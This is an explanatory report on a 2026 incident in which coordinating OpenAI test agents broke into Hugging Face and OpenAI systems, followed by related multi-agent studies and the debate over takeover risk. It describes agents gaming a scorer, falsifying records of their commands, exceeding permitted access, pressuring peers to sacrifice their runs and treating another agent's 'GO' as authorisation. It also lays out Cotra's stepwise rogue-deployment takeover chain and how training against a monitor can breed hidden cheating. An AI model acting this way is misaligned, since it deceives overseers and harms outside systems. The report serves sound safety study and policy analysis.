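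OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board. Erasing the messages had not changed the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place while the first board existed, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating in unauthorised ways.

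### A scorer that OpenAI did not use

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and let some of them run for days. Only a small minority of the agents ever used the board.

Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not lead to the flag. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

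The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But their instructions warned that other routes would fail. Some agents had also read the ExploitGym paper online, which describes a scorer that checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to find out how it worked in order to fool it. Many hoped that Hugging Face held clues. Their goals now formed a chain:

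```
pass the security task
  <- get a passing score, though the task seems impossible
    <- convince the scorer that the flag came from the intended flaw
      <- find out how the scorer works
        <- find private records of earlier tests
          <- break into Hugging Face
```

People had set only the top-level goal. Between 9 and 19 July, agents broke into live systems at Hugging Face and research infrastructure at OpenAI, copied private data, and falsified parts of the records of their actions. OpenAI found that none of this improved the agents' scores.

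Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Most of the 100 had several motives:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
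| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the labels agree with the agents' messages. In those messages, agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something useful.

The agent in Anthropic's package incident did not stockpile resources, unlike the 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details. An agent on OpenAI's shared board had more reason to collect things it did not need, because one of several hundred others might need them. OpenAI noticed that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and information for the group. A group whose members face many different obstacles may therefore behave more like Bostrom's power-seeking machine than any member would alone.

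The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task, and many that wrote that it was not. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Unlike Mythos 5, which had kept writing that its targets were not real, these agents usually made no such excuse. In July, before the transcripts came out, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. It also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's impression fits the later evidence better than Fortune's suggestion does.

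### A coordinator, recruiters and volunteers

Unlike the village-hall team, whose roles the scaffold assigned, these agents divided the work among themselves. Who did what depended a good deal on each agent's budget, the amount of computation it could use before it had to submit an answer.

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder, whose own budget was running out, sent the newcomer its notes and handed over its research. The newcomer wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and it became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work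 that originated with the coordinator.

The most unusual jobs were experiments that could end an agent's own run. For example, agents tried to find out what the scorer did after a submission, but an agent stops running when it submits. Using the board, one agent could submit and arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others, though it would never see the result itself. The coordinator told some long-running agents to act as recruiters, and they looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

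As an invented example, say an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment would end its run but has a 10% chance of raising 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. The experiment would add 0.3 expected passes among the other agents and lose 0.02 from the agent's own task, so an agent that values the others' scores as much as its own should volunteer. One of the actual agents, which still had a very large budget, hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero.

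Recruiters could also be pushy. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to delay taking part by two hours. Another agent told it to honour its commitment. The recruiter argued that the volunteer had already seen its flag by illegitimate means and so had nothing to lose, while the results could save hundreds of others. The volunteer was reluctant, but its reasoning suggests that it eventually agreed.

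The argument depended on the agents' mistake about the scorer. An agent that had seen its flag could have submitted it and passed, so the volunteers were giving up something valuable. Hundreds of agents made this mistake, and talking to one another did not correct it. The warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about errors spreading between agents applies here, though the agents' shared model and shared reading probably mattered as much as their messages.

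Not every agent put the group first. The one that first proposed sending back information about the scorer later prepared an experiment to do so, but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its own task was too great. Still, Wijk and colleagues found little free-riding and only a few explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for the same favour. Most agents shared what they found with no clear benefit to themselves. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the company's training in teamwork could explain this, but the investigators did not examine the training.

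Together, the agents did things that one agent probably could not have done. After several failed attempts, one volunteer received help from about half a dozen others and sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted from them. An agent that worked alone and submitted its flag in the first few hours would have scored better than a volunteer that gave up its run.

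### Conflicts, refusals and a "GO"

The agents developed rules for sharing tools and avoiding clashes. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and each "owner" controlled a piece of work. These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, the agent that owned a shared file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

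At other times the rules were only for show. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another complained that a group of agents kept blocking its team's work and ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let readers check who had written them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

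A signature can show which agent sent an instruction, but not whether that agent was authorised to give it. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

In an ordinary team, an agent has good reason to follow such messages, because its lead is working for a user. On the board, neither agent had a user's permission to attack Hugging Face, so neither could give that permission to the other. The agent had a sound objection but dropped it after a message from an equal. A goal can spread through a group this way even if most members would not have chosen it.

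Some agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed away, and OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical and left the board's projects alone. Another agent kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's computers. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, though some only briefly.

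The agents also seem to have had stronger reservations about deceiving a person than about breaking into a computer. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, apparently the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems, vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. By contrast, the Mythos 5 agent at AISI invented false identities to pressure a maintainer.

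No agent reported a problem to a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One wrote that it was not its task to report exposed login details. Others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why. The investigators think some outside process probably shut them down, since the agents had not been expecting to run out of budget together. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

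After that, agents at OpenAI continued to attack the company's own infrastructure until 19 July. On that day, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access. Stopping the first group had left what it built in place, so another group that had taken no part in the original work could continue it.

People were slow to connect the two companies' problems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents, which they had linked to the break-in by the next day. By then, agents had been inside OpenAI's shared service, on and off, for more than three weeks.

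### Six days with the transcripts

The evidence for how the agents behaved is unusually extensive but hard to check. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of which were pieces of files. This was too much for three people to read in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

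GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It once described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's software without making clear that the change was malicious. It also made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked selected passages themselves, but the analysis ran to more than a thousand pages. The broad facts, such as the number of messages and the existence of a coordinator, are therefore more reliable than percentages that depend on an AI's judgement of motives.

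Missing records were a smaller problem by the end. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, and the analysis agents found the exact action behind 93 of them. From this and other checks, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack, so a shorter investigation could have missed most of it. Even the full set might not reveal an agent that had falsified its records well enough.

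OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates, agreed the seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the published text. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning. They could not run the research model themselves, and they did not examine its training or the attacks on OpenAI after 13 July. METR received about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, but no other payment. The investigators acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders had influenced some of their judgements about editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

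Almost all the evidence about the months of training before the attack comes from OpenAI. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the causes as ones it can fix, and the outside investigators did not check its report. But the report includes details that embarrass the company, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue.

### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI blamed four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It traced the first three partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Attempts to probe beyond the permitted tools became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorised communication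 overall stayed fairly level during that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended flaw is useless in 30 to 40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360 of them. OpenAI's count of impossible tasks may be lower because its scorer accepted a correct flag however the model had found it.

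Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board. The two effects are hard to separate because an agent with an unsolvable task tends to work until its budget runs out. Either way, the agents had little reason to stop, unlike Anthropic's internal research model once it could quit without penalty. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising unsolvable tasks and stopping.

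The agents also ran without most of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate of attacks could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the scaffold and standing instructions from its public products, though this figure is not an average over many models and situations. OpenAI's technical report calls these experiments preliminary. In one place it says the production set-up came from ChatGPT, and in another it says the set-up came from the programming tool Codex.

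If the reduction is real, it is large, but running many agents at once can offset much of the benefit. If 20,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking out of their sandbox, 20 will break out on average. If each agent's risk falls 100-fold, there is still an 18% chance that at least one will break out, assuming that the agents act independently. That agent could tell the others how to do the same, although agents under the safer instructions should also be less likely to act on what it tells them.

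OpenAI reported that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company ran this comparison knowing what to look for, so the monitoring may do less well on a new kind of incident. Monitoring also depends on staff acting on alerts, and they let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

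### Planned teams can be less safe too

The agents on the board formed a team that nobody had planned. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined planned teams that had no reason to attack anyone, and both found problems that were less common with a single agent.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, who all ran on the same Claude model and shared a goal. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

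The two aims conflict. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 people, so even a perfect program would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives, and the teams more often chose money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

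Better models did not always have larger gaps. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on different work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who leave it to others to help in an emergency. An agent that writes one part of a program may never run the whole program and see whom it misses. If it does see the harm, it may decide that the problem belongs to another agent. This is partly a side effect of agents staying within their assignments, as developers want them to. The agent at OpenAI made a similar excuse when it decided not to report exposed login details because that was not its task, even though it had already gone far outside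 its assignment in other ways.

Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. On the sepsis task, the reliable fix was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one agent to be responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any other agent's work. The experiments used only Claude models and tasks with deliberately incompatible goals, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary projects.

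Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. In 77 scenarios, several users needed the same limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a budget for computing. The researchers compared a team, in which each user had an agent, with a single agent that served everyone. These are the average results for sharing a computing budget, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

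| Model | One agent for everyone | Team that could talk | Team that could not talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Communication helped here, but it did not make up for having nobody in charge of priorities. Larger teams also left more of the work undone. Among teams that could talk, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. But at the clinic, Opus 5 teams did worse when agents could message each other than when they could not. In the scenarios where information about an urgent patient arrived in pieces, some agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to get the patient an appointment in time.

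Agents using the GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Agents using Opus 5 never did this. The group usually got better results in runs with this interference, so a developer who looked only at the group's total would miss the harm to individual users.

The teams in this study seem much more passive than the agents on the board, almost all of whom joined in. One likely reason is that the agents at OpenAI shared an obstacle and could add to the common effort without taking anything from each other, whereas in the computing scenarios one user's gain was often another's loss. OpenAI had also trained its research model to collaborate, and a coordinator on the board kept handing out work.

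Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a team lead improved results on the shared budget at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single agent. At the clinic, clear booking rules raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% without a lead. But a lead makes a team better at whatever the lead is trying to achieve, and the coordinator on OpenAI's board organised hundreds of agents to cheat.

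The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' study had the different job of protecting the patients. A developer can appoint such an agent only in a team it knows about, and OpenAI believed its agents were working alone. To deal with unplanned teams, the company is isolating its agents more strictly and training them to distrust instructions from sources they cannot verify. An agent with that training should ignore a stranger's "GO" but must still obey the lead of its own team.

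## How far are these events from a catastrophe?

The attacks of July 2026 cost several organisations data, time and rebuilding work, but no report describes any deaths or injuries. A catastrophe would mean harm to a very large number of people, or a loss of control that nobody could reverse. Roughly five things separate the two:

1. agents acquire a harmful objective that outlasts the task that produced it
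2. they pursue it for a long time without anyone noticing
3. they get computers and money that their developer cannot take away
4. they gain a means of doing damage on a large scale
5. people see the danger too late, or see it and fail to act

These events need not happen in order, and success at one makes others easier. A single break-in at a hospital or power company could kill people even if most of the other events never happened, but somebody could still switch the agent off afterwards.

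### From a break-in to mass harm

Good evidence of a lasting objective would be an agent that kept doing something harmful after it had finished its task, or after it had an honest way to finish. No published account of the July incidents describes one. The closest case was on 19 July, when agents running on a different model took up an earlier group's work at OpenAI. The project outlasted the agents that began it, but its aim was still to beat a test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of apocalyptic environmentalism, finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more worried. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) summarises his September essay as saying that AI is already misaligned enough to do catastrophic damage and lacks only the ability.

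There is more evidence of agents working undetected for long periods, though much of it shows only that nobody was looking. Google announced in September that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May. Anthropic took until September to find an intrusion from January. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki since May, and that outside researchers found them only in late summer. Some of those agents pretended to be the wiki's administrator. The evidence would be stronger if agents had studied the people monitoring them and changed their behaviour over months to avoid attention.

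Agents have independent resources if copies of them keep running after the developer has shut down everything it knows about. Nobody has reported this. But Hugging Face found that the agents had set up self-restarting processes on 11 of its machines, and it had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. Agents later gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence does not rule out that the agents left hidden copies there or stole their own weights, but he doubted that they had.

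Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, considers this step very distant because AI needs humans to provide electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock. This is a good argument if the AI owns its data centre, but a weaker one if it uses somebody else's, because people can maintain the machines without knowing what is running on them.

Agents seem further from having the means to cause large-scale damage. The July agents mostly copied data and altered records. An agent that took control of a power grid or a weapons system, even in a realistic exercise, would be much more alarming. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor single out cyberattacks as urgent because agents can carry them out alone. They want separate defences against biological and military risks, and reject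 the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself.

The human response has been mixed so far. Rebuilding a cluster did not stop the agents that were attacking Hugging Face. Something at OpenAI apparently did eventually, though nobody has publicly explained what, and OpenAI had missed warnings since May. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complain that the public learned in August that things were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. In a real failure, people would know about a group of rogue agents and be unable to remove it, or refuse to make the sacrifices needed to do so.

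### Cotra's estimate

The most widely discussed estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at METR and was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Writing in a personal capacity in late August, she said the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her post at length.

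Cotra was comparing the attack with the reward hacking that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent would typically edit a test or open a file of answers. Since then, the number of agents had grown from one to more than a thousand. They cooperated, worked on projects that outlasted any one agent's run, and had become more deceptive. She did not mean that takeover had a 50% chance.

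She began the investigation believing that the agents were trying to get the answers to their tasks. She changed her mind about how serious the attack was when she found that they already had a way to produce the answers, were trying to deceive the scorer about it, and had falsified their records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators had, an agent had run one command while the record showed another. More than a dozen agents had helped develop this trick. They meant it for an automated scorer, but the investigators were reading the same records.

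Another jump of this size, Cotra argued, could motivate agents to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that run inside an AI company without any human having started them. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she described how this might lead to a takeover:

```
agents with an impossible task gain permission to start new agents
  -> the new agents, which nobody monitors, help the first ones cheat
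    -> they recruit each new model, or tamper with its training data
      -> they weaken the company's monitoring
        -> the company hands more and more of its work to them
          -> governments and armies come to depend on its models
```

She thought a hidden group might number 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 agents and still use too little of a company's computing to be noticed. Staff might mistake its sabotage for sloppiness, because agents already make strange mistakes. If agents could not already set up such a group, she expected them to be able to within six months (by about the end of February 2027) unless security improved dramatically. She did not predict a takeover by that date.

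The path depends on how long the group can stay hidden. Cotra accepted that more time would give people more chances to find it, but said it was not obvious that doubling the time would get it caught. Suppose staff have a 10% chance of discovering the group each month. Its chance of staying hidden would be 53% for six months, 28% for a year and 8% for two years. At that rate, a slow takeover would probably fail unless the group could weaken the monitoring early, as Cotra fears it would.

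Her estimate also measures only part of the distance to a takeover. By July the agents had become more numerous, cooperative, ambitious and deceptive, which affects whether they would attempt a takeover and how well they would work together. They had made much less progress towards secure computers of their own, and none that we know of towards a means of mass harm. So even if their conduct was more than halfway to a takeover, their power could have been much less than halfway.

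One jump does not establish a trend either. Break-outs in Anthropic's sandbox tests became much rarer within months, which suggests that developers can make models behave better, although the newer model more often suspected that it was being tested.

### Why it may be much less than half

The agents' goals stayed within the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the attackers were mostly trying to learn about the scorer so that they could deceive it, and an agent with that aim has no reason to continue once its run ends. Cotra accepts that limited budgets strongly shaped the agents' behavior. She thinks that if they had been able to start other agents, they would have told them simply to help with cheating, and the new agents would have had no submission to make and no reason to stop. This is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen. Helping with a test is also very different from wanting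 control of an army, which an agent would be unlikely to need for a better score.

The agents also paid little attention to people, which Cotra calls one of the most comforting facts about the case. Agents made so much noise after gaining administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July that the security team noticed and quickly shut them down. But she suspects that the agents overlooked people and studied the automated scorer only because they had read a paper describing it. If the paper had described human reviewers, they might have read the staff's Slack messages and kept quiet whenever somebody grew suspicious. Researchers could test this by giving other models the same impossible tasks and an altered version of the paper. They cannot test the original model, because OpenAI has cut off access to it.

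OpenAI had also removed most of its usual safeguards. Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares this to taking the seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes out of cars before crash-testing them. The comparison fits the company's public products, since their normal set-up seems to make such attacks much rarer. It fits Cotra's scenario less well, because the takeover she describes begins among the agents that a company runs internally. Those were the agents running without most of the safeguards, and in July they did real damage.

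The agents' poor coordination is another reason for doubt. They already had a working cheat, yet they spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. In *Import AI 471*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson from the same events. He worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans, and that their willingness to sacrifice themselves would make them hard to fight.

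Patel's suggestion helps reconcile these views. Copies of one model with nearly the same instructions behave rather like one person, so if one decides to join a conspiracy, the others probably will too. Likewise, if one misreads the situation, the others probably will as well, so even in a large group, none is likely to correct the mistake.

Security specialists mostly blame OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at the company, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the attack, and that talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility. The columnist Parmy Olson also objects to dramatic descriptions of the agents in The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026). She writes that none of their behaviour requires loyalty or a fear of death,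 and that a scientist could describe a virus in the same terms.

Cotra answers that words like "goal" are justified if they help people predict what a system will do, as they do for animals and companies. Olson is right that such words can mislead people about who is to blame. But a virus can kill millions without wanting anything, so Olson's comparison offers little reassurance about the danger.

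Some people were reassured by how little harm the attack did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander replied that the first edge of a hurricane may bring only light rain. He argued that before July one could just about believe that AI would never try to hack people unprompted. Now that this has proved false, he argued, we can judge the likely damage from what we already know about hacking and the pace of AI progress, and one mild case adds little. His argument is persuasive about hacking, but it leaves open how much further an agent would have to go to cause a catastrophe.

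Gyges notes that there was no big incident between July and late November, and credits companies with watching their agents more closely. They probably are, but several of the year's break-ins came to light four to eight months after they happened, so four months without a known big incident is not strong evidence that none occurred.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their broader view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan explained that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable model and its effects on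 the world, both good and bad. He expects AI to transform society over decades, which would give people time to find and deal with each danger.

After the 2026 incidents, the two of them kept this framework but admitted some mistakes. They had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while a company was still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

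They now describe the Hugging Face attack as mainly a security failure that known methods would have prevented. Unlike many security specialists, they do not think those methods will be enough for more capable agents, and they want much more investment in controlling agents from outside. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how AI companies organise their work.

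Narayanan and Kapoor's most important claim here is the "continuity hypothesis", which holds that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while agents are still too weak to do serious harm, and that the public reaction then pressures companies to fix it. The summer of 2026 seems to fit, because the agents were bad at hiding and the reaction was fierce. Narayanan and Kapoor say that what the companies do next will test their framework.

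This evidence is limited because it comes only from agents that people caught. If another group had hidden successfully, outside observers would have seen the same events in 2026. Cotra doubts that the next group will be as easy to detect, because it could hide its actions better and companies could fix the visible symptoms without removing the cause.

Cotra also answers the bottleneck argument. New technology spreads slowly through hospitals, courts and factories, but her scenario begins inside an AI company, which adopts its own models almost immediately. Slow adoption would still matter later, since agents can take control of an army through its software only if the army relies on agents. The two sides may give such different timescales mainly because Cotra is asking when agents could gain a foothold in one company, while Narayanan is asking when AI will transform everything else.

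Her scenario would be much faster if AI could take over AI research. In the title of their August 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor claim, based on two case studies, that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. That limit would slow the scenario down. However, METR found in November that models were improving even on tasks that are hard to score, so the essay's finding may not hold for long.

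*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Both could be true. A danger would still matter if it took 30 years to arrive, and the longer timescale would mainly give people more chances to correct their mistakes.

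### Do plans in plain English make agents safer?

In 2023, some writers thought that agents like AutoGPT might be safer than other kinds of AI because they plan in ordinary language. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made this case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. People give such an agent its goal in words, and it stores its beliefs and plans as text, so they can read why it is doing something and edit the plan if they disagree. That April, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, similarly argued that agents that think in English are extremely easy to interpret.

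The Hugging Face records support the claim about reading. The agents that faked their commands did not fake their chains of thought, where they wrote openly that they were about to do it. The investigators could recognise a fake partly because the reasoning did not match the recorded command. The messages on the board were mostly understandable, even though agents had to clip them to fit into folder names.

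But readable reasoning helps supervision only if someone reads it in time and it is reliable. It can even make supervision worse if the supervisor believes it, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did when Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated.

The evidence gives less support to the claim about goals. The sentence in the July agents' instructions told them to use a particular flaw in a program, but they pursued a passing score by almost any route. That tendency seems to have come largely from training. Editing the instructions does not remove a tendency learned in training, though it sometimes suppresses it, as the "DO NOT ATTACK" section did in most of AISI's simulations.

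Training could also make a model's written reasoning less honest. Cotra warns developers against using the same monitor to supervise a model and to train it, because the model may learn to write reasoning that gets past the monitor. This can happen even if developers only discard the runs in which the monitor catches cheating and train the model to imitate the rest. Suppose the model cheats in 10% of attempts, and its written reasoning conceals the cheating in one of every 20 of those. The monitor catches 90% of the open cheating and 10% of the hidden cheating. Hidden cheating then rises from 5% of all cheating to 32% after one round of training and 81% after two. Total cheating falls from 10% of attempts to about 0.6%, so the monitor seems effective, but it misses most of the cheating that remains.

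Companies differ in how well they guard against this, and outsiders cannot always tell. In November 2026, Redwood Research wrote that it did not understand whether Google DeepMind intentionally trains its models on their chains of thought. Retiring models whose reasoning reveals what they are doing is a slower kind of selection, and harder to avoid. OpenAI withdrew one such model. If companies keep doing this, they may end up with models that misbehave without showing it in their reasoning. Cotra described agents as reasoning out loud in English "for now".

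Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Herd were right that plain language would greatly help investigators. Without it, we would know very little about why the July agents acted as they did, but it has been much less useful for preventing attacks.

### How companies, staff and governments reacted

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said that its models could now take dangerous actions without human direction. For two weeks, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many research jobs also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. Forlini (2026) stressed in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training.

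Alexander took the pause as evidence that the incident was more than marketing, because a company is unlikely to invent a story that delays its own products. That seems right, provided the company was not going to stop the machines anyway. But the pause lasted only two weeks. At the pace METR measured in November, models' time horizons grow by about 9% in that time. Less than two months after the attack became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models.

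Many people inside the industry wanted more than a pause at one company. In July, nearly 1,400 technology workers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution. In a September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call.

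When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes him as convinced that the companies were not nearly careful enough, though not especially concerned about human extinction.

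These people know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, so they are worth listening to. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a figure like Hubinger's, and colleagues who talk to one another every day don't form their views independently. Breakthrough Journal mentions a suspicion that AI leaders also want a slowdown to escape the enormous cost of competing. That could explain the position of some executives, but hardly that of employees who gave up their jobs.

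Governments have moved more slowly. Members of Congress demanded urgent action in August (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The state's case does not depend on whether the agents were a step towards takeover. It is close to Khlaaf's view that this was a preventable failure by a company, and it could create some of the liability that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

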